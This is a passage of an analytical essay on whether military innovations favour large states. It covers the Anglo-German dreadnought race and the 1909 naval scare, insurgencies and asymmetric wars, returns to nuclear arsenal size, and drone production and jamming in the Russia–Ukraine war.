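A finished ship then needed a dock, a base and a crew of 700 to 1,100. The new British base at Rosyth in Scotland was due to take seven years to build, and Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal before its dreadnoughts could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. McKenna also warned against keeping all of Britain's existing battleships in service alongside the 12 dreadnoughts expected by 1912. The extra men and dockyards would cost too much, so 12 older ships would have to be retired.

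| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 |
| 1907 | 6 | 0 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909 | 3 | 4 |
| 1910 | 4 | 2 |
| 1911 | 8 | 4 |
| 1912 | 5 | 3 |
| 1913 | 5 | 5 |
| 1914, to August | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 34 | 23 |

*Dreadnoughts launched for each navy, including battlecruisers, which had similar guns but less armour and more speed. Australia and New Zealand each paid for one of the British ships.*

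A ship still needed a year or more of work after its launch. When the war began, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts in service and Germany had 17. *The Making of a Naval Race*, published by 1914-1918-online, gives totals of 45 and 26 when ships under construction are included, and argues that Britain had won the race almost as soon as it started. That was not clear at the time, because Germany launched ten dreadnoughts from 1908 to 1910 and Britain launched nine.

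HMS Dreadnought cost about £1.8 million and the first German dreadnoughts about the same. Later ships were larger, and by 1914 they usually cost between £2 million and £3 million.

### The British scare of 1909

Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German Navy Office, had persuaded the German parliament to fix the size of the fleet by law. The law required 38 battleships and 20 armoured cruisers by 1920, according to an answer in Hansard (1910), and set how many ships the navy would start each year. British planners could therefore predict the German fleet several years ahead, as long as Germany kept to the timetable and built each ship in the expected time.

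In late 1908 they began to doubt both assumptions. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that German yards already had orders for battleships they were not due to start until April 1909. Trevor Dawson, a director of the British arms firm Vickers, went to Danzig to check. The Schichau shipyard refused to let him in, so he walked onto the ice outside and saw that workers had started on the keel of a large battleship. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour and guns, for the second half of 1909. The main British arms firms together used about that much in a year.

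British intelligence had been collecting evidence about Krupp's expansion since 1905. In July 1908 Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, concluded that once the new plant was working, Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year and finish each within three years. The Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, had recently estimated Britain's own maximum at six a year, each taking two years. Britain had always relied on outbuilding a rival after the rival had begun, and Slade thought this was no longer possible.

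McKenna presented the problem to Parliament on 16 March 1909. A year earlier the government had expected Germany to have nine dreadnoughts in early 1911. He now expected 13 during 1911 and possibly 17 by April 1912. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, thought Germany could have 21 by then and did not rule out 25. The government asked for four new dreadnoughts and for permission to order parts for four more if necessary. The opposition wanted all eight at once, under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait."

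Germany had only ten dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. At the end of March 1909, Tirpitz admitted that he had promised two contracts early, which he said was to get a better price. The reports of early contracts were true, but the ships, the Oldenburg and the Goeben, did not enter service early because German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship. Seligmann blames last-minute design changes, slow inspections and late armour. Krupp and its partner Dillinger made almost all of the navy's armour plate, so Tirpitz had little power to hurry them. The British had looked mainly at gun mountings and slipways, where German capacity had grown, and largely missed the delays in armour.

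Seligmann makes a strong case against some historians' suspicion that the Admiralty exaggerated the danger to get more money. McKenna had come to the Admiralty to restrain spending, and the admirals on its board threatened to resign if the government ignored their warnings. Internal naval documents still described the early contracts as fact in 1913, when there was no longer a budget to win.

The scare affected the balance in 1914 because Britain ordered all eight ships. Without the second four, it would have started the war with 25 dreadnoughts in service against Germany's 17, unless it had ordered more in later years.

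### Why Britain could pay for more ships

Britain won the battleship race even though Germany was the larger industrial country, with about 65 million people to Britain's 45 million and about twice the steel output. Germany also needed a large army because it had land borders with France and Russia. In 1904 it spent £36.6 million on its army and £10.7 million on its navy, while Britain spent £29.2 million on its army and £36.8 million on its navy. The navy therefore received 23% of combined army and navy spending in Germany and 56% in Britain.

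Britain was also better at raising taxes. Its navy budget rose from £35.1 million in 1909–10 to £40.6 million the next year (Hansard, 1910). David Lloyd George, the finance minister, had opposed the larger programme, but in April 1909 he proposed higher taxes on large incomes, inheritances and land to pay for it and for old-age pensions. The House of Lords rejected his budget, which forced an election. The government lost its majority but stayed in power with Irish support, and the budget passed in April 1910.

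The German central government depended mainly on customs and taxes on goods, because the member states kept most direct taxes. Its debt doubled between 1900 and 1908. Chancellor Bülow tried to extend inheritance tax in 1909, but the Reichstag refused and he resigned that July. From 1912 Germany gave priority to its army. As in Gennaioli and Voth's model of early modern war, a government's ability to raise money at home mattered more than the country's size.

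The historian Jon Sumida argues in *In Defence of Naval Supremacy* (1989) that money shaped British policy well before Germany became the main concern. Naval spending had more than doubled since 1889, and the Boer War had left the government in debt. Fisher got his post in 1904 by promising savings. According to Sumida, he wanted the battlecruiser to replace both the battleship and the armoured cruiser, so that the navy could buy one type of large ship instead of two. With its thin armour, a battlecruiser would have to hit the enemy first from far away, but Sumida thinks the navy then turned down the best aiming system on offer.

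McKenna's figures support the financial part of this argument. He calculated that naval spending in 1909–10, adjusted for loans, would still be £4.7 million below its 1903–4 level. Britain had built its first dreadnoughts while cutting total naval spending, partly by scrapping older ships. However, the navy kept ordering battleships alongside battlecruisers, so Fisher never got the single type that Sumida describes, and the large programmes after 1909 ended the savings.

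### Countries that bought their battleships

Brazil ordered its first two dreadnoughts from Britain when coffee and rubber were bringing in a lot of money. They were among the most powerful ships in the world, but Brazil had not reformed the navy that had to run them. Within months of the ships' arrival in 1910, their crews mutinied against flogging and turned the guns towards Rio de Janeiro, and the government gave in.

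Brazil's neighbours responded, with Argentina buying two dreadnoughts from the United States and Chile ordering two from Britain. Brazil then ordered a third, the Rio de Janeiro, but rubber prices fell and it could no longer afford the ship. At the end of 1913 it sold the unfinished ship to the Ottoman Empire for about £2.7 million.

The Ottomans wanted the Rio de Janeiro because of their rivalry with Greece, and they already had another dreadnought, the Reşadiye, under construction in Britain. Public donations helped to pay for the two ships. The British government seized both at the start of August 1914, after an Ottoman crew had arrived to collect the Rio de Janeiro and three months before Britain and the Ottomans went to war. Britain also took over one of the Chilean ships in September. All three fought for Britain at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

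Greece did no better with the dreadnought it had ordered, which was to have a German hull and American guns. The hull was unfinished in Hamburg when the war began, and the American company sold the guns to Britain.

A country that bought a battleship depended on the builder's government until delivery, much as a company that rents computers depends on their owner. It also needed foreign shells and spare parts afterwards. Argentina got its ships because the United States was neutral in 1914 and had no urgent need for them. Buyers with enough industry could escape this dependence by also buying the knowledge to build the ships themselves. Japan, which already had large shipyards and steelworks, ordered a battlecruiser from Vickers in 1910, sent engineers to learn from its construction and built three more like it at home.

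Ottoman ministers had been negotiating an alliance with Germany in secret since July and signed it on 2 August, so the seizure did not create the alliance. It did anger the Ottoman public and make it easier for ministers to accept a replacement ship. The Goeben, one of the two ships behind the scare of 1909, reached the Dardanelles on 10 August, and Germany handed it over with its German crew still on board. In October it attacked Russian ports under the Ottoman flag, which brought the empire into the war.

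### What Horowitz's theory explains

Mainly rich countries had dreadnoughts, as Horowitz's theory predicts for expensive innovations. Navies that already ran battleships did not have to change their organization much to adopt dreadnoughts, which helps explain why Britain's head start was so short.

France is a good test of the organizational half of the theory. *Power and Arms* (Larsen, 2018) repeats Horowitz's example of the French navy, which between 1850 and 1880 was the first to have shell guns, a steam-powered warship, an ironclad and a steel-hulled warship. It gained little from any of them because its officers disagreed about how to use them. The same thing may have happened with dreadnoughts. France spent slightly more on its navy than Germany in 1904. But from 1906 it built six battleships with only four 12-inch guns each, and it had fewer than five dreadnoughts when the war began.

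Britain and Germany both adopted the dreadnought successfully, so the outcome of their race depended on what 29 ships could do against 17.

### What a larger fleet could achieve

In one version of Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat, a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because each extra ship adds guns and gives the enemy another target to destroy. If 29 ships fought 17 equally good ones until one side had none left, the larger fleet would win with about 23 still afloat (the square root of 29² − 17²).

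The obvious response for a smaller fleet is to avoid fighting to the end. The two main fleets met only once, at Jutland on 31 May 1916, when Britain had 37 dreadnoughts and Germany 21. Britain lost three battlecruisers and over 6,000 men. Germany lost one battlecruiser, one older battleship and about 2,500 men. When the German fleet faced the whole British line, it turned away behind smoke while its destroyers fired torpedoes, and the British turned away to avoid them. The battle is poor evidence about returns to scale because the larger fleet could not use most of its guns for long.

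Britain still got most of what it wanted from having more ships. It cut off Germany's overseas trade for the whole war, and the German fleet was too weak to break the blockade. Geography also helped a lot, because German ships had to pass Britain to reach the Atlantic.

### Mines, torpedoes and submarines

Much cheaper weapons could also sink battleships or drive them off. A German submarine of 1910 cost a little over 2 million marks, about a twentieth of the price of a new German dreadnought. In September 1914 one of these submarines sank three old British cruisers in about an hour and a half, killing nearly 1,500 men. The British then moved their main fleet from its base in Scotland to the north coast of Ireland for fear of submarines, and a mine there sank the Audacious, one of the fleet's newest dreadnoughts. In March 1915 Ottoman mines sank three older British and French battleships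 and stopped their attack on the Dardanelles. In 1918 a small Italian motorboat sank an Austro-Hungarian dreadnought with torpedoes.

The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Sir John Fisher's Naval Revolution* (1999) that British leaders had foreseen this, and that Fisher planned to protect Britain with "flotilla defence". Large numbers of submarines and torpedo boats would make the Channel and the North Sea too dangerous for an invasion fleet, and fast battlecruisers would defend the empire's trade further away. Lambert also argues that by 1914 Winston Churchill, who had replaced McKenna, intended to buy submarines instead of some of the battleships in the next programme. If he is right, the dreadnought counts that alarmed Parliament mattered much less to the people running the navy.

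The 1909 budget does not fit this account very well. It set aside £500,000 for submarines, less than a third of the price of one dreadnought. Fisher also fought hard for the eight large ships, six of which were ordinary battleships. He may have believed in flotilla defence but found it easier to get money for battleships. Historians still disagree about how much of his plan was ever official policy.

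Mines and submarines were better at keeping an enemy out of an area than at protecting one's own ships there. Although the Ottomans could close the Dardanelles, the British and French navies could still stop Ottoman merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Countries with weaker navies could therefore avoid invasion fairly cheaply, but long-distance trade in wartime still depended on the stronger fleet.

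Submarines did threaten that trade when Germany used them in large numbers. Germany built more than 300 during the war, and in April 1917 they sank over 800,000 tons of merchant shipping. Continued losses at that rate could have forced Britain to make peace. Britain responded by grouping merchant ships into convoys, which needed hundreds of warships to escort them, many of them American. By the second half of 1918, Allied and neutral shipyards were building merchant ships faster than Germany could sink them.

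## Insurgent rifles and small nuclear arsenals, where size did not decide

People who argue that widely available weapons favour large states usually cite siege guns, railways and battleships. These examples prove little because they were chosen because they fit the argument. Armies have adopted hundreds of weapons since 1400, so a historian could find many that helped large states even if most did not. A fairer test includes weapons that do not fit easily. Automatic rifles spread to armed groups all over the world, but large armies became worse at defeating the groups that carried them. Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to diffusion because only nine states have them, but those states' arsenals differ so much in size that they are a good test of returns to scale.

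### Cheap rifles and roadside bombs

During the Second World War both sides shipped semi-automatic rifles, machine guns, mortars and grenades to Asia and Africa. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft notes in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) that these weapons stayed there after the war, along with many local soldiers who knew how to use them. Factories in the Soviet Union, China and elsewhere then made tens of millions of Kalashnikov rifles, which often sold for a few hundred dollars. Explosives were cheaper still. Between 2006 and 2011 the US Congress gave over $18 billion to the Pentagon office for countering home-made bombs, which killed more American troops in Iraq than anything else did.

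A large army also has plenty of rifles, along with aircraft and artillery, but it can only use them against people it can find. Insurgents live in small groups among civilians, and local people know who they are, but foreign soldiers do not. Suppose a district of 100,000 people contains 1,000 insurgents, and soldiers judge correctly 90% of the time whether someone is an insurgent. If they checked everyone, they would arrest 900 insurgents and 9,900 innocent people. Twice as many soldiers would finish sooner but arrest just as many innocent people, some of whose relatives might then join the insurgency. Raising the soldiers' accuracy to 99% would cut wrongful arrests to 990.

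Insurgents also have a narrower aim than the army they are fighting. Like the armed villagers of Mughal India, they can succeed by making the territory more trouble to control than it is worth. A foreign occupier can withdraw, so the insurgents only have to keep fighting until it does.

This strategy also has drawbacks. Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article *How the Weak Win Wars* explains that guerrillas need a refuge and a population willing to feed and inform them. They also leave their farms and families in the enemy's hands, which can be disastrous if the enemy is ruthless. Between 1830 and 1859, Russia defeated the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus partly by cutting down the forests of Chechnya where they hid.

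### How often weaker sides won

Arreguín-Toft collected about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger than the other. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, but its success rate fell from each half-century to the next.

| | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
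| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

*Results of very unequal wars, from Arreguín-Toft.*

A low λ alone cannot explain the last row, because even with a low λ the stronger side should have won more than half the time. The stronger sides may have committed only a small part of their resources, or the weaker sides may have had to achieve less to count as winners.

The threshold for a very unequal war is also lower than it sounds. Arreguín-Toft measures power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces, and includes wars in which one side had at least ten times as much power as the other. A state with 3.2 times as many people and soldiers as its opponent meets this threshold. Many wars were far more lopsided. In 1965, for example, the United States had about ten times as many people and soldiers as North Vietnam.

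Arreguín-Toft attributes these outcomes to the two sides' strategies. He divides strategies into direct ones, which try to destroy the enemy's forces, and indirect ones, such as guerrilla war and systematic attacks on civilians, which try to break the enemy's will. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when their approaches differed. Wars with differing approaches also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7 when the approaches matched.

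This explains little of the trend, however. Wars with opposite approaches rose from 5.9% of the total in the first half-century to 22.2% in the last. If the success rates for each type of war had stayed constant, that shift would have lowered the stronger side's share of victories from about 74% to 67%, but the share actually fell by 39 percentage points.

His coding may exaggerate the weaker sides' success, because he counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. When a war went through several strategies, he used only the last, and many records of colonial wars omit both the strategy and the number of troops. He concedes that the colonial wars may be a special case but argues that they still contradict the idea that power decides wars.

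### Mechanized armies and 286 insurgencies

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, object that Arreguín-Toft mixed conventional wars and urban revolts with guerrilla wars. They call his ten-to-one threshold arbitrary and point out that his tables do not control for terrain, type of government or how unequal the two sides were. Their study covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, all involving guerrilla warfare and at least 1,000 battle deaths.

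Great powers defeated 81% of insurgencies before the First World War and 40% afterwards. Other states defeated 80% before the war and 33% afterwards. A standard index of national power, which combines population, industry and military strength, predicted government victories before 1918, but in most tests it had no clear link with them afterwards.

Lyall and Wilson blame the way armies changed. Nineteenth-century soldiers took or bought their food from local people, so they learned the language and knew who was feuding with whom. Modern soldiers travel in armoured vehicles, live on large bases and get their supplies from abroad. Vehicles also need crews and mechanics, which leaves fewer soldiers to walk around and talk to people.

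They estimate that after 1917 the most mechanized armies were about half as likely to win as the least mechanized. Governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars after 1945, while the others won 41 of 103. Occupying a foreign country lowered a government's chance of winning by 59%, and mountains made no clear difference. The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. For example, when insurgents had both foreign aid and a refuge across the border, the confidence interval for the fall in the government's chances runs from 52% to 119%, although a probability cannot fall by more than 100%.

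Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04 to see how vehicles affect what soldiers learn. The 4th Infantry Division had ten soldiers for each vehicle, and the 101st Air Assault Division had 68. The 101st ran 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot, with 20,000 soldiers. The task force that included the 4th ran 169 a day, mostly in vehicles, with 35,000. One soldier from the 101st said it was impossible to make "eye/hand" contact at 20 to 30 miles an hour.

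The comparison is only suggestive, as Lyall and Wilson acknowledge. They surveyed 25 soldiers and marines, and the 4th's area included Saddam Hussein's birthplace, where hostility was probably stronger. The 101st's success also did not last. Months after the division left Mosul, insurgents overran most of the city's police stations.

The larger study has similar problems. Governments may have sent helicopters to the wars that were already going badly. The mechanization figures describe a country's whole army before the war, which may differ from the force it sent. Lyall and Wilson say they probably missed nineteenth-century insurgencies that governments wiped out, although including them would make the decline steeper. Controlling for each decade did not change their results, which makes it less likely that mechanization merely coincided with decolonization or the spread of nationalism.

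### Foreign suppliers

Many insurgents who beat a great power had another great power's support. The Soviet Union and China armed North Vietnam, and the United States, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan supported the Afghan rebels who fought the Soviet army in the 1980s. Counting only the insurgents' own resources makes these wars look more unequal than they were. A rebel group may be able to buy its own rifles, but it is much less likely to be able to make anti-aircraft missiles.

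Foreign support was one of the strongest predictors of government defeat in Lyall and Wilson's study, but Arreguín-Toft found that weaker sides could win without it. Those that received none were still three times as likely to win when the two sides used different approaches as when they used the same one.

### Biddle on skill in battle

Mechanized armies struggle against insurgents partly because they were built for large battles, where numbers should matter more. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that even in those battles, how an army uses its forces explains the result better than how many it has. Modern weapons can kill almost anything their users can see, so sending more troops forward in the open mainly gives the enemy more targets. The "modern system", which armies had developed by 1918, relies on spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups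 while others fire to suppress the enemy, and defending in depth with reserves behind the front.

Biddle found that population, army size and similar measures predicted the winners of wars since 1900 little better than a coin toss. He then studied three battles in detail. In one, in March 1918, German infantry with hardly any tanks broke through a British line that had too many men at the front and too few behind it. In another, Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked in Normandy with over a thousand tanks after a huge air bombardment. The Germans had prepared a deep defence, and the British tanks ran ahead of their infantry. The attack stalled after about seven miles, and the British lost several hundred tanks.

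The third battle was an American victory over Iraqi armour in 1991. Biddle used computer simulations to see what would have happened if the Iraqis had dug in properly and posted lookouts. Simulated American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans kept their better tanks and sights.

The historian Lawrence Freedman objected in a 2005 review that a theory of battle is not a theory of war. Armies with excellent tactics can still lose wars, as Germany did in both world wars. Lyall and Wilson's results support his objection, since they attribute governments' failures against insurgents to the machinery of the modern system. The direct evidence for the theory is also limited mainly to a few battles, because no large dataset records how well each army used cover.

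Biddle expects the larger of two armies to have an advantage when both have mastered the modern system. A small state can therefore use skill to offset size only while its larger rival is less skilled.

### How many warheads are enough?

Even a small nuclear arsenal is very expensive. In 2015 Britain put the price of replacing its four nuclear-armed submarines at £31 billion, with another £10 billion in reserve, and it still relies on the United States for the missiles. Britain has only about 225 warheads, while Russia has more than 4,000.

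The United States studied the effect of additional warheads in the 1960s. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, gave Congress these estimates in 1968.

| One-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union | People killed | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 77% |

The first hundred warheads destroy over half of Soviet industry, and the last 800 add almost nothing to that figure.

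Britain's arsenal would do far less damage than even the first row shows, because its warheads are only about a tenth as powerful and it keeps just one submarine on patrol at all times. During the Cold War its planners aimed to be able to destroy Moscow and perhaps a few other cities. They reasoned that the Soviet Union would not think conquering Britain was worth that loss. A small country can deter a large one with less destructive power because the large one has less to gain from conquering it.

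The weapons also have to survive a surprise attack. Suppose a state has 20 missiles in fixed silos, and each enemy warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If the enemy fires 20 warheads, about four missiles survive. If it fires 40, on average fewer than one does. A larger arsenal therefore helps the attacker greatly against silos, but not against a submarine it cannot find. The great powers have invested heavily in trying to find hidden weapons. According to research cited in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, states have constantly tried to make their rivals' nuclear forces less likely to survive.

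### Do larger arsenals win crises?

A small arsenal may be enough to prevent an invasion but still leave its owner at a disadvantage in a less important dispute. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that the state with more warheads would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore accept a higher risk of one. Suppose winning a crisis is worth 10 to each side, while a war would do 100 in damage to one side and 200 to the other. The first will accept up to a 10% risk of war and the second only 5%, so the second should back down first. In a study of 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises, Kroenig found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way.

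Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 that demanded a change in another state's behaviour. They found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory, and that using them as a punishment would do too much damage to the user's own interests. They allow that the weapons may still deter attacks.

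Kroenig compares the sizes of arsenals, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly ask whether having any nuclear weapons helps. Kroenig (2013) nevertheless attacked their data on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. He pointed out that almost nothing in the data predicted success, and that in 10 of 29 versions of the analysis nuclear states did significantly worse. He took this as a sign of faulty coding. A reader suggested that weak states may make threats only when they expect to succeed, which would make them look effective. Kroenig replied that Sechser and Fuhrmann had ruled this out themselves.

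Kroenig's result also depends on his choices of coding and method. Higgins et al. reanalysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the advantage of a larger arsenal disappeared under other reasonable choices. An assured ability to strike back after an attack seemed to matter instead.

The political scientist Charles Glaser raised a more basic objection in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable. He argued that Kroenig had not overturned the older view that superiority matters little once each side can destroy the other. If the two sides in the earlier example would lose 1,000 and 1,100 in a war, they would accept risks of 1% and 0.9%, a difference that could hardly decide a crisis.

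More statistics may not settle this. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) criticizes both camps because most of their studies do not properly account for how states choose which threats to make. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that crises work in different ways, so the results depend on which ones researchers include. The evidence that extra warheads help is weak, and even Kroenig's evidence concerns bargaining. It does not suggest that Russia, with nearly twenty times as many warheads as Britain, could safely invade it.

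### When extra resources stop helping

Extra resources help the stronger side less when the weaker side has a limited aim. Guerrillas could help persuade the United States to leave Vietnam, but North Vietnam took Saigon in 1975 with regular divisions, tanks and heavy artillery. The Chinese communists also finished their civil war with large conventional armies. A limited aim is less useful against a government fighting in its own country, because that government has nowhere to withdraw to. Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009 after a war of more than 25 years.

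Size also matters less when the targets can hide, as guerrillas can in a city, infantry under cover and submarines at sea. This protection lasts only as long as the larger side cannot find them. Better sensors, informers or drones can make its firepower useful again.

Finally, extra weapons add little once a side can do enough damage to achieve its goal. The amount of damage needed depends on what is at stake. Britain's nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982, because nobody expected Britain to use them over a territory with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants. Britain had to send more than 100 ships to take the islands back.

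## Drones in the Russia–Ukraine war

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had about four times Ukraine's population and eleven times its economic output. Both countries now make drones in very large numbers, so the war is a rare chance to see what happens when a large state and a much smaller one both have a cheap new weapon.

### From hobby drones to state contracts

In 2022 most Ukrainian drones were Chinese quadcopters designed for photographers, especially the DJI Mavic, which cost around $2,000. Volunteers bought them with donations, and soldiers used them to find targets for artillery and to drop grenades. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian army study, Molloy quotes an operator who says that new antennas and signal boosters increased a Mavic's range from 3 to 15 kilometres. Other volunteers built attack drones in garages from racing drone parts.

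The Ukrainian government started its own programme, the Army of Drones, in July 2022. At first it also relied on donations, and Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, repeats the nickname "crowdfunding war". In 2023 the government removed import duties on drone parts and let manufacturers earn a profit of up to 25% on state contracts. In the first half of 2026 its procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias (very roughly $7.5 billion), twice as much as a year earlier, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Для війська за пів року законтрактовано БПЛА на 333,6 млрд грн* (2026).

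Russian volunteers also sent Mavics to the front. In 2022 the Russian government bought long-range Shahed drones from Iran, a much poorer country, then opened a factory in Tatarstan to make its own version, the Geran-2.

### Attack drones, long-range drones and interceptors

The most common type is the first-person-view drone, or FPV. The pilot wears goggles that show its camera feed and flies it into a vehicle, a trench or a soldier. A basic one costs about $300 to $500 and can fly 10 to 20 kilometres. Many miss or lose their signal, but if one in five $500 drones hits, each hit still costs only about $2,500.

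Molloy reports that small drones cause 60% to 70% of Russia's equipment losses and about 80% of battlefield casualties. These shares may be somewhat too high, because drones record their hits on video and artillery does not. Ukraine also used more FPVs partly because it was short of shells.

Long-range drones follow a programmed route to targets hundreds of kilometres away. Most estimates of the price of Russia's Geran-2 range from $20,000 to $70,000, and Ukraine's FP-1 costs about $55,000. Ukraine also has "middle-strike" drones for hitting supply lines, command posts and Russian drone crews behind the front.

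Interceptors are small, fast drones that ram other drones or explode next to them. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, cites a charity that pays less than $2,000 for each. A Patriot missile costs several million dollars, so it makes little sense to fire one at a Geran-2.

Russia has responded with jet-powered Gerans, which are harder to intercept. It launched 1,400 of them between the start of June and mid-August 2026, compared with 180 in all of 2025, according to Daily News' *Виробництво реактивних "шахедів" у рф перевищило випуск звичайних "Герань-2"* (2026). In September it launched more than 2,730. *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026) reports President Zelensky's estimate that Ukraine stops about 55% of jet-powered drones and over 90% of ordinary ones. By that estimate, a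 jet-powered drone is more than four times as likely to get through, so it is worth buying even at four times the price.

### How many drones each side makes

Many published figures mix up drones that a country has made, ordered or received with those it only plans to make.

| Date | Country | Type of drone | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ukraine | All | Made in the year | About 5,000 |
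| 2024 | Russia | All | Made in the year | Over 1.5 million |
| Late 2024 | Ukraine | All | Yearly capacity | 4 million |
| 2025 | Ukraine | FPV | Made in the year | 4.5 million |
| January 2026 | Russia | Probably long-range | Plan | 1,000 a day |
| July 2026 | Ukraine | All | Yearly output | 10 million |
| July 2026 | Ukraine | All | Target | 20 million a year |
| August 2026 | Ukraine | Long-range | Current output | 300 a day |
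| August 2026 | Ukraine | Long-range | Plan | 1,000 a day |
| August 2026 | Russia | Jet-powered | Monthly output | About 3,000 |
| October 2026 | Russia | Jet-powered | Monthly output | About 2,000 |
| October 2026 | Russia | Probably long-range | Ordered for 2026 | Over 100,000 |
| November 2026 | Ukraine | FPV | Made in 2026 | 8–9 million |

The figures for 2022 and 2025 come from Molloy, who calls the growth between them a 900% increase. It was about 900-fold, although the 2025 figure includes only first-person-view (FPV) drones.

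*Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports Zelensky's figure of 10 million drones a year and his target of 20 million, which depends on foreign support. The 10 million figure is plausible, since РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* later put FPV output alone at 8 to 9 million for 2026. But the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* projected a capacity of only 7 million for the year.

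In October the Ukrainian defence ministry reported that deliveries to its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025. According to h.ua's *Міноборони* (2026), that figure covered only FPV drones. The headline of Powers's article described this as a 370% rise in production, but it was a rise of almost 270% in deliveries. FPV production seems to have roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026, so deliveries may have grown faster because the agency was buying a larger share of factories' output.

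By October the agency had ordered four times as many drones in total as in the whole of 2025, but only 54% more FPVs, so its orders for other types must have grown much faster.

The Russian figures are less certain because most come from Ukrainian officials, who have a reason to stress the threat when they ask allies for money. The figure for 2024 comes from Vladimir Putin. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in January 2026 that Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day, as Литвин reported in *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу* (2026). He presumably meant long-range drones, since Russia was already making about 4,000 drones of all types a day in 2024.

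That plan would amount to 365,000 drones a year. But *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence put Russia's whole order for 2026 at just over 100,000. Estimates of jet-powered drone output also differ. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* gives 3,000 a month, while the same outlet's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives 2,000 a month and also reports a stockpile of about 10,000 piston-engine drones.

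Ukraine's long-range drone output is close to Russia's. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts Ukraine's output at 300 a day, or about 110,000 a year. These totals don't measure range, speed or warhead size, and Russia also fires many more missiles.

Russia may pull ahead in 2027. Zelensky said intelligence officers had obtained Russian documents showing plans to spend $12 billion that year on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. At $100,000 each, that would buy 120,000.

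### Chinese parts, radio jamming and pilots

An FPV drone needs four electric motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a circuit board that keeps it stable. China makes most of the world's supply of these parts and of the magnets and battery cells inside them. A drone assembled in Kyiv from Chinese parts counts as Ukrainian, so production figures overstate how self-sufficient the country is. Molloy writes that Ukrainian manufacturers have been replacing Chinese products with their own, such as a copy of the Mavic called the Shmavik.

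The Chinese government has restricted exports of drones and parts since 2023, but both sides still buy them, often through other countries. In 1914 Britain could stop the Ottoman Empire from getting its battleships by seizing two hulls, but millions of small motors that also have civilian uses are much harder to stop. Even so, China could probably do more damage to either side's drone production than the other side can, and it has closer ties with Russia than with Ukraine.

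Both armies jam the radio link between the pilot and the drone. In 2023 most FPV drones used frequencies around 868 and 915 megahertz. According to Molloy, pilots later spread out over a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A 90-watt jammer delivers 3 watts per megahertz across a 30-megahertz band, but only 0.1 watts per megahertz across 900 megahertz. Covering the whole range takes many more jammers, and much of the front does not have enough.

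Soldiers can also tune in to a drone's analogue video signal and see where it is heading. Digital links that keep changing frequency make this much harder. Some drones connect through Ukrainian mobile phone networks instead, and others have software that steers them through the last part of the flight after the signal is lost.

The most reliable way to avoid jamming is to connect the drone to the pilot with a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds from a spool as the drone flies. The spool can double the price of an FPV, and its weight means the drone can carry less explosive. Russia was first to use these drones in large numbers. In spring 2025 Ukraine struck Russia's only optical fibre factory, in Saransk, and Russia became more dependent on Chinese cable.

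These changes can make a large stockpile lose much of its value within months. A country that orders a million identical drones pays less for each one, but half of them may not work against new jammers. This limits economies of scale in production, unless the manufacturer can update the software or replace the radio.

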